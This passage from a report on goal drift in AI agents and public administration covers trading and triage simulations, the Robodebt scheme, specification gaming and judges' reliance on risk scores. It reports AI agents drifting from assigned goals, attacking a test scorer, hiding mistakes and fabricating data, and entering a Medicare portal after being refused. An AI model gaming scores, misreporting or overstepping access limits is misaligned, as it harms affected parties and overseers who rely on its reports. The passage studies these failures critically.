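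The researchers also emptied the record at the end of the temporary phase but left the instructions and the portfolio in place. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase, which suggests that the growing complexity of the portfolio had not caused it. In a further test, GPT-4o mini and Sonnet each continued from the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it did when continuing from its own record, and Sonnet scored above zero for drift through action. Most of these differences were not significant either.

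Better evidence for imitation comes from a simpler task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If a model got every step right with the same probability p, and a single error spoiled the task, half of all attempts would have failed after

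H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. For p = 0.99, H is about 69. But the models' accuracy did not stay constant. It fell as the task went on, and even the best model in this test failed more than half its attempts within 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested how models' earlier errors affect their later accuracy by rewriting their previous answers and varying how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the number of earlier turns stayed the same. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in those records still reduced their accuracy. Removing earlier turns from the record lessened this effect.

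"Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An AI agent handling a benefit claim has to refer back to what it has already done, so it may still show the effect.

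An arithmetic slip also differs from a change of goal, and a record can interfere with a task without the model imitating it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a 2026 paper on similar simple tasks, found that inserting blocks of text disrupted the model's running count far more than it disrupted the processing of each item.

### Taking over another model's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and standard and thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model ten times in most settings. The instructions were stricter than before and told the agent to apply its goal to the shares it already held as well as to new money.

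Their score measures the portfolio at a single moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget.

If an agent with a $100 million budget holds $80 million in shares that fit the goal and $20 million in shares that do not, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The agent can bring its score back to zero by correcting its portfolio. Because the formula has no baseline and no running total, its scores cannot be compared directly with those of Arike and colleagues.

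Every newer model showed little or no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued to drift, generally further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal.

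Taking over after a temporary goal was harder for the newer models. GPT-4o mini had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit, and a newer model took over ten steps after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the clean ones they had inherited, which is another case of drift through inaction.

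An agent's past actions can also keep it pursuing a goal that has been replaced. In another test, an agent spent 15 steps maximising profit, then researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The standard versions of Claude and Qwen consistently carried on maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The thinking version of Claude usually switched too, and in one run its output described its earlier trades as the opposite of its mandate. A department that amends an AI agent's instructions midway through a case could face the same problem.

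Menon and colleagues looked for a simpler trait to predict which models resist drift. They gave agents instructions to maximise profit, then a user message asking for lower emissions. The two GPT-5 models followed the instructions every time, and Qwen came next, although it had done poorly after takeovers. The Gemini models had switched goals easily in the earlier test, but in this one they usually followed the user. Whether a model obeyed its instructions in a direct conflict was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a drifted record.

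### The emergency-room queue

To test whether the results held outside trading, Menon and colleagues built a simulated hospital queue. They instructed the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of medical condition. They then used news of patient deaths and warnings of legal trouble to push it towards treating the sickest first. The score is the number of inversions (pairs of patients in the wrong order under the instructions) divided by the largest number possible for that queue.

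Suppose Mr Hale and Ms Ortiz have insurance and minor injuries, while Mr Denny has chest pain and no insurance. Only pairs that mix insured and uninsured patients can be in the wrong order, so there are two possible inversions.

| Order of the queue | Inversions | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Hale, Ortiz, Denny | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Hale, Denny, Ortiz | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Denny, Hale, Ortiz | 2 of 2 | 1 |

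A doctor would choose the last order, which has the worst score. The test measures whether an agent obeys its instructions. If a hospital were legally required to treat Mr Denny first, an agent that scored 1 would be following the mandate.

Most newer models also resisted the pressure here, but the standard Gemini model and the thinking version of Claude did not. Takeovers caused less trouble than in the trading fund. The next table shows which models returned to the assigned goal, with little or no remaining drift, after taking over GPT-4o mini's record.

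| Model | Trading, after pressure | Trading, after a 32-step temporary goal | Triage, after pressure | Triage, after a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
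| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Menon and colleagues think the difference arises mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio. They also mention the length of the simulations and the models' own values as possible causes. But if the models favoured medical need, one would expect them to drift this way more readily, and they did so less readily. Each triage experiment had only five runs, too few to determine which explanation is right.

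*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) does suggest that values matter. AI agents received 12 programming requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The models broke instructions most readily when the comments appealed to security or privacy, and violations tended to increase over the 12 requests. A model that resists drift in one task may also give way in another. GPT-5-mini had been steady in the trading fund, but in every run of this study it was breaking an instruction to put speed ahead of security checks by the ninth request.

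Some of these violations would look different in a public body. One instruction told the agent to pass on users' personal records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. If data protection law forbade this, an agent that began anonymising the records would drift from its instructions but move closer to the mandate.

### Asking an agent for its goal

The easiest way to check for drift would be to ask the agent what its goal is. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of runs that included a temporary goal, and used another model to classify the answers. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal or mix it with the right one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely drifted, always stated the right one. In one run, the question led GPT-4o to identify high-emission shares that it still had to sell.

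Later results are less encouraging. In one of Menon and colleagues' runs, Qwen correctly wrote that profit was now its only objective and named two poorly performing shares as candidates for sale. It then kept both, citing the lack of an explicit order to sell.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models follow constraints they can accurately restate. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafted research proposals from briefs with fixed constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, a simulated user asked for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate query to have the model restate the constraints, which were still in its record. The restatements were almost perfect, but the proposals often broke the constraints.

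Estimates of how often models depart from constraints they have restated correctly depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the proposals, the share with at least one such departure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the departures that Opus found stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from runs under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

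In longer tasks, models can also act against their own stated judgement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examined seven recent models that resumed a task from a summarised record. Six of them often continued a course of action that was outside the task's scope and that they called harmful when asked directly.

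Asking an agent about its goal can therefore give useful warning of a problem, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent is acting on that goal. If Joan's caseworker asked the agent whether it considers all the evidence, the agent could quote the statute accurately and still leave out the letter from Joan's sister.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The newest models in Menon and colleagues' tests date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the trading experiment with models released in 2026. Kruthof's study and the UK investigation do include 2026 models, and both found that models departed from what they had been told or could themselves state. However, neither used a drift score that can be compared with the earlier results.

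The trading tests also don't cover the longest tasks. Arike and colleagues noted in 2025 that some AI agents were already solving problems that required millions of tokens, far more than the roughly 100,000 in their own records. They also advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

It is unclear whether drift keeps growing over long tasks. In Kruthof's six-turn test, adherence to the constraints levelled off after the second turn, although the proposals kept getting more complicated. Kruthof also cites work by Dongre and colleagues, who found that drift in conversations settled at a stable level. Stable drift can still do harm if it is large enough. Conversations of a few turns are also weak evidence about a case that stays open for months.

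Longer tasks may also lead an agent to depart from its mandate while still pursuing its goal. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) studies persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, which developers encourage because it improves results on long tasks. Persistence becomes dangerous when the agent cannot finish without breaking a rule. In one OpenAI evaluation that the paper describes, a model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but the task's documentation called for a public submission. An agent that breaks such a limit to finish the job has departed from its mandate, but a score based only on the goal could miss this.

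### When a case file changes hands

The closest parallel to the takeover tests in public administration is a long case that passes from one AI agent to another, or from one version of a model to the next. Suppose an AI agent has worked on Joan's appeal for months and has repeatedly marked relatives' letters as irrelevant. The supplier then replaces the model, and the new version receives the file and the original instructions. Even if the new version might read every letter in tests that start with an empty file, on Joan's appeal it might follow the entries it inherited and set the next letter aside.

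This is an inference from simulations. The models in the takeover tests received another model's full record as the history of their own task, whereas a real handover might provide only a summary or notes. That could weaken the effect by removing examples, or strengthen it by presenting an old mistake as settled fact. Kruthof cites work by Khraishi and colleagues in which a single handoff between models shifted results in a consistent direction, so the problem is probably not confined to simulated hedge funds. The triage results suggest the problem may be weaker in simple, well-defined tasks.

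The risk of goal drift also depends on how an office organises its work. If the AI agent starts each claim with an empty record, drift within a task cannot explain a decline from one claim to the next, such as summaries that mention relatives' letters less and less often. That decline would require a link between claims, for example a shared memory or old summaries that staff supply as models for new ones. In investigations, appeals and other cases that stay open for months, the agent can drift within a single case.

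An official who takes over a file can also inherit a colleague's mistake, but he may pause at an entry that looks odd. An AI agent's records may contain no odd entry, because goal drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). An entry such as "relative's letter, not medical evidence" is accurate, and a reader would have to compare it with the statute to see what had gone wrong.

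## How the meaning of a task changes in practice

Under the ministry's guidance, "Relative's letter, not medical evidence" is correct for Joan Pritchard's file. The meaning of the task changed earlier, when the guidance took the place of the statute. This is an interpretation shift, in which people or systems come to understand a task differently while its official wording stays the same. It can happen at any step between an Act and the letter to a claimant, even when no official is selfish and no AI agent loses its goal.

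### From the statute to the software

Suppose the ministry wants software to sort claims like Joan's before a caseworker opens them. The statute uses the word "reliably", but the software needs a number, so ministry staff and the supplier translate the word into a number step by step.

| Step | Text or setting | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A payment for anyone who cannot work reliably | Nothing yet, but the word calls for judgement |
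| Guidance | Medical evidence of limits on most days of the month | People with fewer bad days that they cannot predict |
| Proxy | The number of bad days a month that a consultant enters on a form | How bad the days are, and anything a relative saw |
| Threshold | Recommend an award at 16 days or more | The difference between a clear case and a marginal one |
| Default | If no form arrives within 28 days, record zero and recommend refusal | The difference between no bad days and no reply |

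Each step has a sensible purpose. Guidance helps two offices treat the same illness alike, a caseworker can check a number faster than a letter, and the default stops unanswered claims from piling up. But whoever writes a step usually works from the previous one, not the Act. The programmer who sets the default has a specification that includes a form and a number of days, but not the Act's requirement that officials consider all the evidence.

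Joan's consultant thinks she has between 14 and 18 bad days a month and enters 16, so she just qualifies. Suppose 1,000 claimants have forms showing 11 to 20 bad days, with 100 claimants at each number. At a threshold of 16, 500 of them qualify. If a manager raises it to 18, only 300 do, and the other 200, including Joan, lose their benefit because of a one-digit edit. The legislature has not amended the Act, and the guidance still reads "most days of the month", which fits 18 as well as it fits 16. Changing the default for missing forms could matter as much. If the consultants of another 100 claimants never return the form, all 100 are affected by whether the default is "refer to a caseworker" or "recommend refusal".

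Such an edit is not always drift. Where the statute leaves room, a minister may lawfully pick a number, and a new minister may pick a different one after an election. Both 16 and 18 might be fair readings of "reliably". Counting a missing form as zero bad days is harder to defend as a reading, because a consultant's failure to return the form has no bearing on whether Joan can work.

A ministry that uses a language model could leave out the number and put the statute's own phrase in the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. The sister's letter could then count again, but the model would supply a cut-off that nobody had written down. Two officials who disagree about a written cut-off of 16 can at least see what they disagree about. To find the cut-off behind a prompt, they would have to give the model the same file with 11 bad days, then 12, and so on, until the recommendation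 changed. They would have to repeat this whenever someone reworded the prompt.

The cut-off may well move, since drift in the trading experiments depended on how strongly the researchers worded the goal. Two models may also set different cut-offs, much as Kruthof's two judges disagreed about which proposals broke their constraints. Those constraints were things like a budget limit, not legal rules. A word like "reliably" leaves more room for disagreement than a budget does, so models could well be less consistent on statutory terms.

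### What Robodebt replaced

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a statute losing its meaning when it was automated. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined the programme, which claimed back benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It ran from 2015 to late 2019 in several versions and under several names, which Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists on its website. At the time, the Department of Human Services ran the payments and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind them.

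Robodebt was automation that followed rules written by programmers, not machine learning from data. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that could take only specified actions. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* describes a range of government systems, from those that calculate a payment by a formula in legislation to those that use machine learning. Robodebt was at the simple end of this range, but its formula was not the one in the legislation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that this simplicity makes matters worse, because anyone could have predicted the harm from the outset.

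The overview of the commission's report, reprinted at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the earlier practice. Human Services had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply pay details. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income over a period, but in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

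The scheme removed most of these checks. Human Services now treated the tax figure as good enough to support a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Officers no longer gathered the evidence, and recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not answer, or the department did not accept their answer, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. The initial plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which works out at about 14 times the old number of reviews per year.

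### Thirteen fortnights of invented income

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 ties a benefit to a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight gets help then. Suppose Liam earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefit. He truthfully reports no income while on benefit. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads it evenly:

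A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total is right, but A$13,000 has moved into the half of the year when Liam earned nothing. To turn this into a debt, take a simplified benefit with invented rates. It pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With no income, Liam is due A$500, which is what he received. With A$1,000, he would have been due

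500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although Liam owes nothing.

Averaging would have worked for him if the employer had given the dates of his job, since A$26,000 spread over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 each, and none of it would have been counted in the benefit period. The scheme did often average over the employment period the employer gave, but employers had to state only the financial year. Exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose shifts varied while on benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies of governments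 since the 1980s.

How much harm averaging did depended on its use as the default when people did not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Some people never saw the letter because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. Others logged in and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that confirming it would trigger averaging. By 27 January 2017, according to Human Services' own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

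The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. The promised savings from the budget package containing the scheme were A$1.7 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the costs to government agencies alone at A$971 million. The commission also knew of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

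### What the lawyers said

According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, Human Services did not name legislation as an obstacle when it first set out the idea for robodebt in a minute of June 2014. Lawyers started to raise the problem within months.

| Date | Who advised | View of averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' in-house lawyers | Might not be consistent with the legislation | In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change |
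| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer at Social Services | Open to the department "as a last resort" | Social Services gave this advice to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | Not permissible for deciding entitlement | The advice stayed in draft and nobody acted on it |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor's office | No statutory basis in one claimant's court case | Human Services set about recalculating her debt and sought a further opinion |
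| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income | In November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

The legal warning was dropped from the proposal in less than a fortnight. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation. By 3 March, the draft for cabinet mentioned neither legal risk nor averaging, and stated that the measure needed no legislation. According to the final version put to the cabinet committee, there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it on 25 March, with the Act unchanged and the method unchanged on paper.

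Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a fortnight. Human Services reworked those cases and continued to average everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's business rules accurately captured the law's requirements, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

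### Drift from the law or obedience to ministers

The officials who built Robodebt drifted little from what ministers had asked for. The government had campaigned on reducing debt, and the commission wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". But the scheme departed a long way from the Act. A minister's wish for savings counts only within the limits of the law, so the officials departed from their mandate even though they were obeying their immediate principals.

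Cabinet's approval did not authorise the change, because a cabinet cannot amend an Act and the paper it approved left out the feature that required an amendment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared that paper, and that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. It also investigated four other people, including Morrison, and found that they had not acted corruptly. That finding clears them of corruption as the statute defines it, but does not show that the scheme was lawful or that they had asked enough questions about it.

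"Drift" is an awkward word for this case because the meaning of the task changed in 2014 and 2015, when officials turned an occasional estimate into an automatic finding. The software averaged incomes from the start, so an auditor comparing its behaviour in 2016 and 2018 would have found much the same calculation. The number of people it reached grew after 2015. Human Services started with a limited release of about 1,000 recipients and was sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and the government extended the scheme to later financial years.

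Services Australia has since changed another practice without any change in the law, though with far less evidence of harm. The national auditor, ANAO, found that the agency had decided to match data under voluntary guidelines instead of the 1990 Act written for that purpose, without documenting a reason or seeking legal advice. The auditor said this change "reduces transparency and accountability to Parliament". IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* quotes this finding and reports that the agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols. The new arrangement may be lawful, but without a record of the agency's reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the change was approved or was drift.

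### When the proxy becomes the task

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Robodebt relied on two proxies, and both failed. The first was a mismatch between tax records and declared income, which was treated as a sign of overpayment. It had been useful in the old reviews because officers chose the 20,000 most suspicious files and then checked them. Planners assumed that hundreds of thousands of other mismatches also indicated debts. The commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money, so a mismatch was weaker evidence of overpayment in the files the scheme added.

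The second proxy, for good administration, was the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. Decision-makers measured success by these two figures, the commission reports in the excerpts that Self Employed Australia reproduces. A false debt raises both figures as much as a real one does, until someone overturns it. Liam's case would have added one completed review and A$5,850. During 2016, briefings to the minister reported unprecedented numbers of reviews and left out the concerns of staff who had seen the errors.

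Robodebt's managers pursued these targets and the software only applied its rules, but an AI agent can look for ways to raise a score by itself. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal terms of a task, or scores well on it, without doing what its designers wanted. Training can produce this without any intention to cheat, because rewarding a high score makes any behaviour that raises the score more likely, including methods the developers never thought of.

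In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The scorer was meant to measure skill at the assigned problems, but the agents put their effort into the scorer itself. A test of hacking ability is an unusual setting, so a ministry cannot infer from this incident how often an office assistant would behave this way.

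Less dramatic versions would be easier to miss. Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI’s systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity also found cases in which the AI hid mistakes and made up data. An invented figure will pass any check that only tests whether the field contains a number. If Joan's department scored its AI agent on the share of files it marked complete, the agent would score as well for dismissing her sister's letter as for reading it, and a caseworker who relied on the recommendation would see a complete file.

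### The same goal by unauthorised means

A delegate can also exceed its mandate while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* confirms that the search was part of an internal test. The deputy prime minister, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said the agent entered them after the portal had refused it some information. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

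The agent was looking for spending figures throughout, so a goal-drift score like the one in the trading experiments would have been zero. But it broke a limit on how it could look for them. Nobody seems to have spelled out that limit for this task, but a human researcher told to look up a figure would understand that a refusal means they should stop looking there. OpenAI acknowledged this when it said that its models "took actions we did not intend". One could call this an interpretation shift, in which "find" came to mean "find by any route". But the episode took place within one task, so it provides no evidence of a gap that widened over months.

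OpenAI, not the Australian government, was the principal, because it had set the task. Services Australia, which ran the portal, was the affected party. It had no record of the agent's instructions and no reason to expect the visit. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. Documents later tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The prime minister announced the intrusion on 24 September.

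OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email. Stone asked how much the government had spent on staff time and outside help for the investigation, and nobody could tell him. He argues that claims about AI's efficiency should count such work, since an organisation that has never used an AI agent may still have to do it.

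Conger and colleagues also describe OpenAI agents that interacted in unapproved ways with the websites of several US agencies. These interactions included an unsuccessful attempt to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI said that none of the US incidents was a breach and that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research tasks. The agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so that incident is a poor guide to how often a product that a department buys would do the same.

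Departments that check only an AI agent's answers will struggle to notice this kind of departure. Suppose Joan's file lacked a hospital record, and her department's AI agent obtained it from a system it had no permission to enter. The summary would be more complete, and a caseworker who compared it with the evidence would find it more accurate.

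## How officials change the way they use an AI system

After a department introduces an AI system, officials' habits can change in opposite directions. Some go back to their old way of working and ignore the system's advice, while others stop checking and approve whatever it recommends. A caseworker who checks the system's summaries against the full case file in the first month, for example, may have stopped by the second year. If the mandate asked officials to consider the advice and then use their own judgement, both groups have departed from it, even if the software hasn't changed.

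Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, cites psychology experiments from a 2015 paper, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and a 2019 paper, in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Hill concludes that neither paper supports a general claim about how managers treat AI. He also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An official who distrusts a system may still follow it because he has no time to do anything else.

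Most of the evidence from real offices predates language models. It concerns tools that give officials a score or recommendation, and the longest record comes from American courts.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and whether he must post money bail first. Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants since 1976. The version used from March 2011 to July 2013, which the Minneapolis Fed reproduces, added points for each "yes" answer to a list of questions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

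Judges had been free to ignore defendants' risk scores. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still depart from the default by giving a reason, even one of only a few words.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

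The law had much less effect on how many people left jail than on bail terms. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by 4 points. This rise could be smaller than the 13-point change in bail terms because defendants who can afford bail get out either way.

The jump in 2011 is good evidence that the law changed judges' behaviour, since little else could have changed so many decisions at once. The effect's slow fade is harder to attribute to habit alone, because Kentucky replaced the formula in July 2013, and the mix of cases and the judges may have changed over four years. The averages also conceal wide variation between judges. *Judging Risk* likewise describes judges' use of the tool as "highly variable" in Virginia, which reformers had held up as a national model for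 risk assessment in sentencing.

Whether Kentucky's judges drifted depends on how one reads their mandate. The law required them to consider the score but allowed them to disagree with it. A judge who considered both the score and the defendant and still set bail was doing what the legislature asked, but one who typed "flight risk" out of habit was not. The count of overrides includes both kinds of decision. The return to old habits was also not entirely harmful, because Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime by released defendants had risen after the reform.

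### A recommendation as cover

A score and a recommendation can affect a judge differently. Two defendants with 13 and 14 points present almost the same risk, but the 2011 law made release the default only for the one with 13. Kentucky's judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and Albright (2025) used this variation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

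Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may blame whoever released him, and the blame is lighter if the official tool had recommended release. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being arrested again, and that the judge would feel the criticism as a cost of 100. Release then has an expected cost to the judge of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If detaining the defendant costs the judge 15 in time and conscience, he detains. A recommendation that cuts the blame to 70 lowers the expected cost of release to 14, and he releases the same defendant on the same facts. (The numbers are invented.)

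This effect is compatible with the fade that Stevenson found. Albright's estimate applies to borderline cases, where a small influence can change the outcome, and many of Kentucky's cases were not borderline.

Judges can also use a score to justify being harsh. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to support punitive conditions. They were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads with few resources, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. A high score helped with all of these. Interviews cannot show how often this happened, but they suggest that a judge may cite a score without having relied on it. Counting every case in which the decision matched the score would therefore overstate the tool's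 influence.

The AI agent's recommendation would protect a caseworker in Joan's office from blame in the same way. If the agent recommends refusal and he refuses, he can point to the recommendation if anyone complains, but if he awards the benefit anyway, he has to explain himself.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Joan's caseworker made an error of omission when he failed to look for her sister's letter.

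The public-administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers' performance with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the prediction more often when they were told it came from an algorithm.

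The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for accepting advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human as when it came from the algorithm.

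Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may wear off as memories fade, but one experiment is not enough to establish whether officials had improved temporarily or differ from other people in a lasting way.

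The experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, so the results are reassuring only about whether officials trust the machine more. An official who defers equally to both would show no automation bias, even though he had stopped using his own judgement. The experiments also put the contradictory evidence on the same page as the prediction, whereas Joan's caseworker would have to open the file to find it.

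*'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers testing a realistic mock crime-prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and that explaining the advice made no difference to their trust. An officer who uses the system this way will catch a faulty recommendation only if it clashes with his intuition. If he accepts advice only when he already agrees with it, he will also make the same decisions he would have made without it, perhaps with more confidence.

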